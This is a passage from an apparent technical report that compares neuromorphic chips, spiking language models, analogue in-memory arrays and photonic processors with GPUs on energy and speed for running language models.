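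Most of that result comes from the energy used to move data. Five steps match a 3-bit number, and the model assumes that sending one bit to the next core takes 0.25 picojoules in a steady stream but 3 as a separate spike, because each spike needs its own address and routing. The conventional network then uses 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 picojoules per connection, and the spiking network uses 5 × 3 = 15 picojoules multiplied by the share of neurons that are active. The two are equal when 5% of neurons are active, which is close to the full model's 5.7%. When Yan and colleagues raised or lowered the energy for moving data by half, the threshold ranged from 3.4% to 10.8%, so the 5.7% figure depends heavily on the energies assumed.

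Better routing could change whether spiking saves energy. In 12 tests on an image classifier called VGG16, spiking used less energy in only one. When the model was changed so that a spike used no more energy per bit than streamed data, spiking used less energy in all 12.

The number of steps matters as much as the spike rate. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) found that a conventional layer used 1.84 times as much energy as a spiking layer running for one step. If both networks skip the same share of their work, a spiking layer running for two steps would use more energy than the conventional layer.

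Language models are far from the favourable range. On seven standard language tests, between 31% and 36% of the neurons in Yan and colleagues' spiking networks spiked in each of three steps. T × a is then about 1, so an average connection is active once per forward pass and the chip has nothing to skip. For a spiking version of Llama 2 7B with 15 steps, they calculate 3.8 times the energy of its conventional twin. (The next section covers measurements of language models on neuromorphic chips.)

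Graded spikes avoid part of this problem by reducing T to one. Some networks also send a spike only when a value changes, which suits video because successive frames are nearly the same. Text has no obvious equivalent, because each new token can differ completely from the last.

### Large batches favour the GPU

A cost of 0.5 picojoules per multiplication assumes that fetching the weight costs almost nothing. That is true only if many users share the fetch. For a batch of b users,

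E(multiply) = E(arithmetic) + E(fetch) ÷ b

If fetching an 8-bit weight from HBM takes 30 picojoules, a plausible round figure, the neuromorphic chip saves energy below these levels of activity:

| GPU batch size | Cost per multiplication (picojoules) | Activity limit, 1 step | Activity limit, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | none | 76% |
| 8 | 4.25 | 43% | 11% |
| 64 | 0.97 | 9.7% | 2.4% |
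| 256 | 0.62 | 6.2% | 1.5% |

A chip with local memory can use less energy than a GPU that serves one user, even if every connection is active. Most of that advantage disappears when the GPU serves 256 users. A neuromorphic chip can also serve several users, but it gains less from this than a GPU does. Spikes from different users' inputs arrive at different neurons at different times, so the chip can seldom use one read of a weight for more than one user.

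Yan and colleagues' model also puts both networks on the same kind of chip, and its results are similar. With four steps and 10% of neurons spiking, the two networks used equal energy when data travelled an average of 0.46 hops between cores. This break-even distance fell to 0.05 hops when both networks could use each weight 64 times per read, so the spiking network would save energy only if almost all its communication stayed inside a core.

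A camera, hearing aid or robot processes a single stream of data, so its batch size is one, whereas a data centre can usually fill a batch. An energy comparison made on one request therefore applies to such devices, but it can be off by a factor of almost 50 for a data centre, going by the first and last rows of the table.

### Lower energy and higher serial speed

To predict speed, a buyer needs a performance model for the neuromorphic chip itself. Intel's researchers supplied one for Loihi 2 in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026). It extends the roofline model from two limits to five:

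time per step = the largest of

- the time for neuron updates on the busiest core
- the time for weight operations on the busiest core
- the time for weight reads on the busiest core
- the bits on the busiest link ÷ that link's bandwidth
- the time for barrier synchronisation

The researchers measured each rate with a small test program that used one part of the chip heavily. They then compared the formula's predictions with the actual running times of single network layers and of an optimisation program, and found a correlation of at least 0.97. They tested single chips running one task at a time, so larger systems could behave differently.

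Assumption 1, that weights come from separate memory, fails for such a chip. Communication then becomes more important, as it does on Groq's and Cerebras's hardware, and a layer's position on the chip affects its speed. If a layer uses M pairs of sending and receiving cores packed into a square, the load on the busiest link between routers grows as M^1.5 ÷ 4. If the pairs form an X, that load is only M, but the layout takes up more of the chip. With 64 pairs, more than fit on one Loihi 2, the load would be 128 for the square and 64 for the X.

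Skipped weights don't always save time either. Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested Loihi 2 and two commercial chips, Brainchip's AKD1000 and Synsense's Speck, in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*. On Loihi 2, the time per step fell in proportion to the weight operations on the busiest core, then stopped falling when neuron updates became the limit. If activity was uneven, the average share of silent neurons was a poor guide to speed, because the other cores had to wait for the busiest one.

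Dividing a layer among more cores lowers the load on each but increases the number of messages. In one theoretical model, doubling the width of a network that already fills its cores requires four times as many cores and creates eight times the message traffic. This makes neuromorphic chips less promising for large language models, whose layers are very wide.

Assumption 3, that every token uses every active weight, can therefore fail without making one user's tokens arrive any faster. Suppose a network has 80 layers, runs for four steps, and takes 5 microseconds per step. If each layer can start on the first spikes from the layer before, the last result appears after 80 + 4 − 1 = 83 steps, or 415 microseconds, which gives about 2,400 tokens a second. If each layer has to wait for its complete input, the pass takes 80 × 4 = 320 steps, which gives 625 tokens a second. Halving the number of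 spikes could nearly halve the energy in both cases, but it will not change the speed if barrier synchronisation accounts for the 5 microseconds.

Assumption 5, that clock rates stay near today's, needs rewording for chips without a chip-wide clock. The relevant rate for them is time steps per second, which varies with the work in each step. Lower energy per operation eases the heat problem that stopped clock rates from rising. Designers could use that margin to make circuits faster, but the neuromorphic chips described here are not evidence that they have.

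The more direct use of an energy saving is to serve more people. If a chip used a tenth of the energy per token, a data centre with a fixed power supply could run ten times as many copies of the model. Total throughput would rise tenfold, but each user would still receive tokens at the same speed.

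## Compare that with what neuromorphic chips have achieved

Researchers have run language models on two prominent neuromorphic chips, Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's NorthPole. Both did better than GPUs in the published comparisons, but the models were small and some of the GPUs ran far below their limits.

### A language model on Loihi 2

The best-documented language model on Loihi 2 has 370 million weights and uses no matrix multiplication. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, restricted every weight to −1, 0 or 1, so the hardware only has to add, subtract or ignore each input. With inputs of 2, 4 and 6 and weights of 1, 0 and −1, a neuron computes 2 − 6 = −4. They also replaced attention with a recurrent unit, which keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with every token:

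new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × contribution of the current token

Here f is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the token. This model has no KV cache, so long conversations don't slow it down. The largest version, with 2.7 billion weights, averaged 49.9% on six language tests, compared with 50.7% for a transformer (the standard attention-based design) of the same size.

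In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu and colleagues moved the smallest version to Loihi 2, with each of its 24 layers on a separate chip. They compared it with two transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU board for robots and other devices. All tests used a batch size of one.

| | Loihi 2, 24 chips | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
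| Weights in the model | 370 million | 400 and 500 million |
| Tokens generated per second | 41.5 | 12.6 to 15.4 |
| Energy per generated token (millijoules) | 405 | 719 to about 1,200 |
| Prompt tokens read per second | 6,632 | 627 to 3,861 |

This is the basis for the headline claim of up to three times the throughput and half the energy. The Loihi 2 system drew more power than the Jetson, about 17 watts compared with 10 to 15, and used less energy only because it finished sooner.

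Abreu and colleagues call the results preliminary. The chips did not run the first and last layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back. Including them would bring the total to 31 chips, but the researchers expect little effect on speed. The model on Loihi 2 was also less accurate, averaging 39.6% on the six tests, where random guessing would score about 33%, compared with 51.1% for the 500-million-weight transformer.

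The GPU results may also understate what the hardware can do. On an H100, the same model generated only 13 tokens a second. The model's weights occupy 0.74 GB at 16 bits each, and an H100 could read them about 4,500 times a second, so software almost certainly caused most of the delay. The Jetson has far slower memory but was about as fast as the H100. If software slowed the Jetson too, better software would reduce Loihi 2's lead.

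Abreu and colleagues first estimated from a single chip that the system would run at 71 tokens a second and use 59 millijoules per token. When measured, the 24-chip system was 1.7 times slower and used almost seven times as much energy per token. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) says that language models on Loihi 2 have up to four times the throughput of edge GPUs and use a tenth of the energy. Those figures are closer to the single-chip estimate than to the 24-chip measurements.

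Idle chips use much of the energy, as in a Cerebras pipeline with a single request. During generation, 23 of the 24 chips are idle at any moment. Reading a prompt keeps them all busy, and the energy falls to 3.7 millijoules per token. Serving many users might have the same effect, but the researchers tested only one user.

### Adding silence to the model

Skipping inputs of zero contributed little to these results. Richter, Lin and colleagues found in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) that only about 10% of the model's weight operations had an input of zero. They retrained the model with a threshold for each matrix. Any input below the threshold becomes zero, and the rest shrink by the value of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, inputs of 0.3, −0.2 and 1.1 become 0, 0 and 0.6.

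The chip could then skip 80% of the weight operations, but the model's average test score fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. A milder version skipped 70% and scored 41.2%.

Richter and colleagues project that the sparser model would generate 224 tokens a second on Loihi 2, using 75 millijoules per token. They calculated the speed rather than running the model on the chip. They multiplied the measured 41.5 tokens a second by five, because only a fifth of the operations remain, and added 7% for lighter traffic between chips.

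This assumes that the time per layer falls in exact proportion to the number of operations. Yik and colleagues found that on Loihi 2 this holds only until neuron updates become the limit. If such fixed work took a fifth of the original time, the speedup would be about threefold, or roughly 120 tokens a second.

The paper's largest claim, 37 times the throughput of a transformer on an edge GPU, matches its figures for reading a 500-token prompt. The projected advantage over the same transformer is sixfold for reading an 8,000-token prompt and about 15-fold for generation. Richter and colleagues also made a sparse version with 2.7 billion weights, but their projections for Loihi 2 cover only the smaller model.

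### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole, introduced in 2023, is a digital chip with 256 cores. Each core has its own memory and a circuit that multiplies vectors by matrices. Together, the cores have 192 MB of memory and read from it at 13 TB a second, about four times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes running a model with 3 billion 4-bit weights on 16 cards, each with one NorthPole chip. Fourteen cards held one layer each, and the other two shared the output layer. The cards formed a pipeline that served 28 users in pairs. Each user received a token every 0.99 milliseconds, for a total of 28,356 tokens a second.

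The researchers ran the same model on GPUs:

| Hardware | Users | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per card | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 1,381 | 19.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 406 | 0.58 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 3,347 | 4.78 |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 0.99 | 1,772 | 42.2 |

The paper's headline figure, that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU, comes from a comparison with an H100 serving one user. When the H100 serves 16 users, NorthPole is about nine times as energy-efficient and delivers tokens to each user almost five times as fast. Compared with the L4, NorthPole produces only 2.2 times as many tokens per joule but is 47 times faster for each user.

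Even these comparisons probably favour NorthPole. The researchers measured the power of its cards but used one fixed figure for each GPU, such as 700 watts for the H100, whatever the batch size. They acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. The GPUs also calculated with 16-bit activations (the values passed between layers), because the researchers knew of no GPU software for 4-bit activations.

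The H100's software was also far from reaching the chip's limit. At 4 bits per weight, the model occupies 1.5 GB, which an H100 can read in 0.45 milliseconds. It actually took 2.46 milliseconds, which means it used about 18% of its peak bandwidth. Software that reached 80%, as the best megakernels do on other models, would take about 0.56 milliseconds and serve a single user faster than NorthPole does. NorthPole would still have the advantage of serving 28 users at its speed.

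### A larger NorthPole system

The next version filled a rack with 288 cards. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, used 84 of them to run Granite 3.3 8B, an open IBM model with 8 billion weights. The system again served 28 users, each with up to 2,048 tokens of context. Each user received a token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 a second, for a total of 10,341 tokens a second. The paper gives no GPU results, but an H100 would need at least 1.2 milliseconds to read the same weights at 4 bits each.

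After two weeks of further training on eight H100s, the compressed model averaged 56.8% accuracy on 19 tests, compared with 56.4% for the original.

The larger model ran less efficiently. Each card produced about 123 tokens a second, a fourteenth of the earlier figure, although the model was less than three times as large. The main reason is probably that many cards were idle. The pipeline had 81 stages, two for each of the 40 layers and one for output, so 28 users could keep at most 28 stages busy. More users would fill the pipeline, but the chips had no room for their caches. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the context to 4,096 tokens, they had to halve the number of users to 14, and total throughput fell by half.

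The whole 84-card system drew 10 kilowatts, which works out to about 1 joule per token. Each card draws less than 55 watts, so the cards account for less than half of the total, and the servers and fans use the rest. The 2024 efficiency figures count only the cards, and including the rest of the server might have halved them.

### What the label "neuromorphic" tells a buyer

Modha (2025) calls the NorthPole chip "brain-inspired, silicon-optimized" in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, a blog post about the larger system. NorthPole keeps memory beside computation, as the brain does, but its neurons do not spike, and its cores perform ordinary matrix arithmetic.

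Appuswamy and colleagues attribute the chip's performance mainly to on-chip memory bandwidth and secondarily to low precision. Like Groq's and Cerebras's chips, it breaks assumption 1, that weights are fetched from separate memory, but assumption 3, that every token uses every active weight, still holds.

The formula for a pipeline of Cerebras wafers therefore fits NorthPole too. The smaller model takes 0.99 milliseconds per token, of which reading 1.5 GB at 13 TB a second takes 0.12. The 8-billion-weight model takes 2.8 milliseconds, of which reading takes 0.31. In both cases about 90% of the time goes to other work, so faster memory would help little.

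The Loihi 2 language model also has less in common with a spiking network than one might expect of a model on a neuromorphic chip. Its neurons send 16-bit numbers, and about 90% of the weight operations have a nonzero input. For both chips, knowing where the weights are and how many of them each token uses is more useful than knowing whether the design is neuromorphic.

### Spiking language models

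Language models that use spikes have mostly run on other hardware. Patel and Singh describe making them either by converting a trained network, which preserves accuracy but usually takes many time steps, or by training a spiking network directly. SpikeGPT, an early example of direct training, came in versions with 46 million and 216 million weights.

On a GPU, spikes can make a model slower. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) tested a spiking model with 194 million weights on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. The model generated 22.8 tokens a second, compared with 91.5 for a conventional GPT-2 model of similar size, and used roughly three times as much energy per token. On an ordinary processor, it reached 80% of GPT-2's speed but still used 22% more energy. GPUs are built for dense matrices and gain little from zeros scattered through them, so these results don't show how the model would perform on a neuromorphic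 chip.

Other groups have designed their own circuits. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) presents a spiking model for text and images, together with an accelerator design for it. It also cites NSLLM, a spiking model with 1.5 billion weights that ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. NSLLM had 2.2 times the throughput and 19.8 times the energy efficiency of a GPU. It also used no matrix multiplication, so the gains may not come entirely from spikes.

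Some results combine measured and simulated figures. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) reports 19 tokens a second at 1 watt for a language model on a neuromorphic processor for small devices. The speed was measured on an FPGA prototype, but the power figure is simulated for a possible 12-nanometre chip. The paper does not compare the processor directly with other hardware because it found no published measurements under matching conditions.

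None of these tests ran a spiking language model on a finished neuromorphic chip. They are evidence that such models can work and that custom circuits can run them efficiently, but they provide no measured speed for a forecast.

### Sensors and robots

Neuromorphic chips are used commercially in small devices that process a steady stream of sensor data. They suit this work because the batch size is one and the input is often silent or unchanged.

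Speck, which Synsense sells, combines a vision sensor and a spiking processor on one chip. *SpikeMLLM* reports that it uses 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. An AA battery holds roughly 3 watt-hours, enough to power the chip alone for eight days to six months during these tasks.

The Dutch company Innatera sells neuromorphic microcontrollers, small processors that interpret sensor signals inside a device. Its co-founder Sumeet Kumar discusses them in Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026). Low power use and quick reactions would also make such chips suitable for small robots.

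Research results from 2026 show much larger gains than those from the language models. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) used Loihi 2 to detect machine faults from sound. The chip processed each sample in 48 microseconds. Including data transfer, it used 0.043 millijoules of dynamic energy, compared with 5.35 for an Nvidia V100S GPU, a 126-fold reduction.

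Dynamic energy is only the extra energy that a chip uses while working. An always-on monitor also draws power when idle, and that idle power can matter more. At a thousand samples a second, the dynamic power would be 43 milliwatts. In the language-model test, where nearly all the chips were idle at any moment, the Loihi 2 system drew at least half a watt per chip.

*Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that a spiking design identified emotions from brain signals in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy that standard neural networks use.

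The chips show an even larger gain in simulating biological neurons, the task closest to their original purpose. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) modelled the nervous system of a worm with about 300 neurons. Loihi 2 simulated the full network 1,211 times as fast as NEURON, a standard simulation program, running on a Jetson board, and used less than a two-thousandth of the energy. It simulated the smallest version of the network 514 times as fast. From the smallest version to the full network, Loihi 2's running time rose by less than 6%, while NEURON's more than doubled. This advantage applies to networks small enough to fit on the chip.

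### The gap in model size

Large language models are much too big for today's neuromorphic chips. *SpikeToken* (Diez and Ghawaly, November 2026) presents a spiking network that splits text into tokens. It needs about 529,000 connections for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, few enough to fit on a single Loihi 2 chip. A language model needs a connection for every weight, and Diez and Ghawaly conclude that current neuromorphic hardware is "insufficient for practical-scale language modeling".

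Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is about 7,600 times as large as the model on Loihi 2 and 350 times as large as the one on NorthPole. These are rough extrapolations from each chip's results:

| | Loihi 2 | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per chip | 12 million | 270 million |
| Chips needed for Kimi K3 | about 235,000 | about 10,000 |
| Measured time per layer | 1 millisecond | 0.07 milliseconds |
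| Tokens per second for one user, with 93 layers | about 11 | about 150 |

The Loihi 2 chip count is probably too high. Abreu and colleagues gave every layer its own chip, whereas the last section's estimate of 25,000 chips assumed that engineers could fill each chip to its stated capacity. The NorthPole count is based on a plan by DeBole and colleagues to put GPT-OSS-120B on 440 cards, for which they report no speed. Kimi K3 would fit in about 36 racks, which would draw roughly a megawatt.

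These speed estimates are optimistic because they assume that Kimi K3's much larger layers would take no longer to run than the small models' layers. Even so, they are well below the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI offers for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers. The measurements on Loihi 2 and NorthPole are therefore no reason to raise estimates of how fast a frontier model can run.

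## Assess computing with analogue circuits and light

Loihi 2 and NorthPole keep their weights next to digital arithmetic circuits. In analogue in-memory computing, the memory cells that store the weights also do the multiplication. This breaks two of the six assumptions, that weights travel to a processor and that arithmetic is digital and exact to a set precision.

### How a memory array multiplies

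The array is a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing. The device's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, represents a weight. Phase-change memory (PCM) and resistive memory (ReRAM) can hold a range of conductances and keep them when the power is off. Engineers often call such devices memristors, short for memory resistors.

The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage, so each device performs one multiplication. All the devices in a column feed the same wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law the wire carries the sum of their currents. Here is an array with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens and currents in microamperes:

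| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 volts | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2, at 0.2 volts | 3 | 4 |
| Current at the bottom | 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.9 |

Both results appear at the same time, and a larger array works the same way. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) assumes 512 by 512 arrays, each of which performs 262,144 multiplications in one step. A conductance can't be negative, so many designs store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

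Everything around the array is usually digital. A digital-to-analogue converter (DAC) turns each input into a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) measures each column's current. A matrix too big for one array has to be split across several. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix fills 64 arrays, and each output is the sum of eight partial results, which the chip converts separately and then adds digitally.

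### The energy cost of conversion

An array with h rows and w columns needs h input conversions and w output conversions for each step, in which it performs h × w multiplications. Therefore

energy per multiplication = E(cell) + E(DAC) ÷ w + E(ADC) ÷ h

Suppose a cell uses 0.001 picojoules, a DAC 0.5 and an ADC 2. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, but they show how the size of the array matters:

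| Array | Cells (picojoules) | Conversion (picojoules) | Share of energy for conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 98% |
| 512 by 512 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 83% |

Even if the cells in the larger array used no energy, the total would fall by only 17%. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, call this problem the "ADC wall" and note that converters can also take up more chip area than the analogue circuits. Ideally, a chip would keep its signals analogue through every layer and convert only the final output, but the signals would then have to remain usable despite the noise added by each layer.

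At 0.006 picojoules per multiplication, the larger array would still use less than a hundredth of the 0.7 picojoules calculated earlier for an H100. The work that stays digital then limits the overall saving. If 5% of the multiplications still use 0.7 picojoules each, total energy falls about 17-fold, and if 20% do, it falls less than fivefold. Xu and colleagues also warn of this limit for models that fit only partly on analogue arrays. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100, but only for models that fit.

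### Precision, drift and rewriting

Converters also limit accuracy. When a column adds 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, the exact result can need 21 bits, but the ADCs in Karfakis and Gupta's simulations have four to eight. Suppose a column's outputs can range from −100 to 100 but are mostly around 5. A 6-bit ADC has 64 levels, so covering the full range makes each step about 3 wide, and a 5 is read as roughly 3 or 6. Narrowing the range to between −20 and 20 makes the steps finer but cuts off every value outside it.

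The stored weights are inexact as well. Programming a device rarely produces exactly the intended conductance, the current fluctuates from one reading to the next, and the conductance drifts over the following days. Every chip has its own errors, so Ulmann and colleagues argue that an operator who copies a trained network from one chip to another must at least fine-tune it on the system that will run it.

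Rewriting a device takes time and energy and gradually wears it out. Most designs with PCM or ReRAM therefore give every weight its own devices and don't rewrite them, so the whole model has to fit on the arrays.

*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) ran a transformer on an IBM chip with phase-change memory. ALBERT reads and classifies text but does not generate it. Its 12 layers share 7.1 million weights on the chip, and each weight used four memory devices. Average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below that of the digital version. Drift lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1%.

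IBM's chip holds 7.1 million weights, so a model with 8 billion would need about 1,100 chips. Taalas fits a model of that size on a single chip. IBM's is a research chip made with an older process, so density should improve, but it would have to improve greatly to match Taalas.

Such demonstrations can also leave out the surrounding digital circuits. In 2023, *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* described a 45-million-weight speech model spread across five IBM chips. The chips lacked the digital cores and SRAM that a commercial product would need for the supporting calculations. An efficiency figure for the arrays alone would therefore overstate the efficiency of a complete system.

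### Language models on noisy arrays

For larger language models, the evidence comes from simulation. In March 2026, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* described earlier work on language models as limited to 1 to 3 billion weights. Karfakis and Gupta have since simulated Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights. On simulated ReRAM with 6-bit ADCs, its average score on four multiple-choice tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0% one day after programming, close to the score expected from guessing.

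One remedy is to train the model with simulated analogue errors so that it learns to tolerate them. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) did this with billions of tokens of text. Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by transforming the numbers that pass through the array. Suppose four outputs are 8, 0, 0 and 0. A Hadamard rotation replaces them with sums and differences divided by 2, which here gives four values of size 4. The ADC then needs to cover only half the range, so its steps can be half as large. A digital circuit reverses the rotation afterwards. Rotating the inputs similarly spreads out unusually large weights, which makes device errors less harmful.

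With these changes, and after subtracting the average input and restoring its effect digitally, Phi-4 scored 72.2%. The extra work came to less than 1% of all operations. The two approaches gave similar results on smaller models in a different simulated setting:

| Average test score | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 72.9% | 36.4% |
| Rotated, without retraining | 78.4% | 42.8% |
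| Retrained by Büchel and colleagues | 79.7% | 45.5% |

Training low-rank adapters, like those that adjust the model on Taalas's HC1, takes less computation. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) trains digital adapters to compensate for the arrays' errors. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.9% without noise, 75.3% with 4% noise and 67.7% with 6.7% noise. In the journal version, Li (2026) estimates that the adapters add only 4% overhead per layer.

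These simulations often put only part of the model on arrays. For Llama 3 8B, *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) put only the attention projections, the fixed matrices that produce attention's inputs and output, on arrays, and only in six of the 32 layers. But a designer may prefer to keep those matrices digital, because Rahman and Qian found in *Attention Under Attack* that the ones producing the queries, keys and values were the most sensitive to analogue noise.

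How a model generates text also affects how well it tolerates errors. Diffusion language models draft many tokens together and refine them over several rounds. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that their quality falls more gradually under analogue noise than that of models that generate one token at a time, because diffusion models finalise each token later, when more of the context is clear.

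### Attention

Attention compares each new token with the keys and values in the KV cache. PCM and ReRAM are too slow to update the cache for every token, and the repeated writes would wear them out, so Karfakis and Gupta use digital circuits for attention.

*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different memory for attention: gain cells, which store each number as charge on a capacitor. A cell takes about 10 nanoseconds to write and withstands frequent rewriting, but its charge leaks away within milliseconds. The researchers simulated circuits for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights in its smallest version, and let each token attend to the latest 1,024 tokens.

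They avoided ADCs by turning each result into a pulse whose length a digital counter measures. Attention for one token took 65 nanoseconds in each layer. Each of the layer's 12 heads, which do separate parts of the work, used 6.1 nanojoules:

| Part of the circuit | Energy per token (nanojoules) |
|---|---|
| Analogue multiplication and pulse circuits | 1.8 |
| DACs | 0.3 |
| Digital control and routing | 4.0 |

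Digital control and routing took about two-thirds of the energy, so perfect analogue circuits would have saved no more than 30%.

Leroux and colleagues report that the design is 300 times as fast as an Nvidia RTX 4090 and uses a 90,000th of the energy. These ratios imply that the GPU took about 20 microseconds per layer and drew nearly 340 watts. But the keys and values for 12 heads take up only about 3 megabytes at 16 bits, which an H100 could read from memory in 1 microsecond. The GPU probably spent most of its time launching small kernels, so better software or larger batches could remove much of the advantage.

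The circuits store keys and values with three bits and replace softmax, the function that usually turns attention scores into proportions, with a simpler one. After fine-tuning, the model closely matched GPT-2 on most tests. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 27.9% compared with GPT-2's 32.6%. GPT-2 is a weak model that scores only 31% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, so several of these tests would hardly reveal a loss of quality.

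Long conversations would need a lot of silicon. In the proposed layout, half a square millimetre holds 131,072 cached numbers. Llama 3.1 8B caches 65,536 numbers per token, so the cache for a 100,000-token conversation would cover about 25,000 square millimetres, roughly half a Cerebras wafer, unless manufacturers stacked the cells in layers.

### Multiplying with light

The simplest way to multiply with light is modulation. A beam of brightness x passes through a pixel that transmits a fraction w of it and comes out with brightness wx. A detector that collects several beams adds their brightnesses. If beams of brightness 2 and 4 pass through pixels that transmit 0.5 and 0.25, the detector receives 1 + 1 = 2.

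Other designs use interference. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam between two paths, delays one half and recombines them. The share of the light leaving through one exit is cos²(φ/2), where φ is the phase difference from the delay. With no delay, all the light leaves through that exit. A quarter-wavelength delay reduces the share to half, and a half-wavelength delay reduces it to zero. A circuit can therefore set a weight by adjusting the delay.

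The inputs still come from electronic memory, and detectors and ADCs have to turn the results back into digital numbers. An n by n matrix gives n² multiplications for 2n conversions, or n/2 for each one, so optical computing needs large matrices to save energy. Some recent devices handle only small ones. The processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026), which is built into a standard server rack, has nine inputs and three outputs, giving 2.25 multiplications per conversion. *LightIN*, a programmable chip that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with about six bits of precision, uses 1.875 picojoules for each multiplication and its addition, more than twice the H100's 0.7.

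Larger optical matrices are hard to build. In *SUANPAN*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the complicated interactions between beams and to the conversions.

### The largest optical demonstrations

Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, single out two processors from 2025, Lightmatter's Envise and Lightelligence's PACE.

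Envise has four optical cores, each with a 128 by 128 matrix, and performs 65.5 trillion operations a second. It runs complete neural networks, and on one image test it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. To get this precision from ordinary analogue-to-digital converters, the processor amplifies the analogue signal before converting it. Fourfold amplification recovers two more of the signal's least significant bits but may cut off the largest values. Lightmatter says in *A New Kind of Computer* that the roughly one million optical components are sensitive to temperature, so electronic circuits have to stabilise each one.

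The Envise processor draws 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, which works out to about 2.4 picojoules per multiplication. An H100 uses 0.7 picojoules at 8 bits and would use about 1.4 at 16 bits. Envise shows that optical hardware can run real networks accurately, but by these figures it uses more energy per multiplication than a heavily loaded H100.

Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* advertises 200 picoseconds per matrix–vector product. But the four cores perform 131,072 operations for each set of products, so at 65.5 trillion operations a second they complete a set only every 2 nanoseconds, ten times as long. The electronics around the cores probably limit the rate.

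A language model would slow the processor down much further. The cores hold 65,536 weights at a time, so running a model with 8 billion weights would mean reloading the cores about 122,000 times per token. Keeping them busy for one user would require about 33 TB of new 8-bit weights a second, ten times an H100's memory bandwidth. With memory as fast as the H100's, each token would take at least 2.4 milliseconds, however fast the optics were. Prefill and large batches would suit the processor better. Its text-generation demonstration used NanoGPT, a very small model trained on a collection of Shakespeare's writing.

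PACE works on a 64 by 64 matrix with an average precision of 7.6 bits and completes a cycle in 3 nanoseconds. It solved Ising problems, which involve finding the best arrangement of many two-way choices that affect each other, about a hundred times as fast as GPUs. Liu, Hua and their co-authors work for the company that makes it. Its 4,096 multiplications every 3 nanoseconds amount to only 1.4 trillion a second, roughly a seven-hundredth of an H100's peak. PACE is faster on these problems because each step needs the result of the one before and the matrix stays in place throughout. This improves single-thread performance, but a language model uses a different matrix at every step.

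Microsoft's analogue optical computer saves energy by applying the same matrix repeatedly without converting the signal to digital form between rounds. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of 16 tiny LEDs, a light modulator with 256 weights, 16 detectors, and analogue electronics that send the result back to the LEDs. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the signal settles after about nine rounds. To reduce noise, the machine then samples the result for 6.4 microseconds, about 35 times as long as the calculation took.

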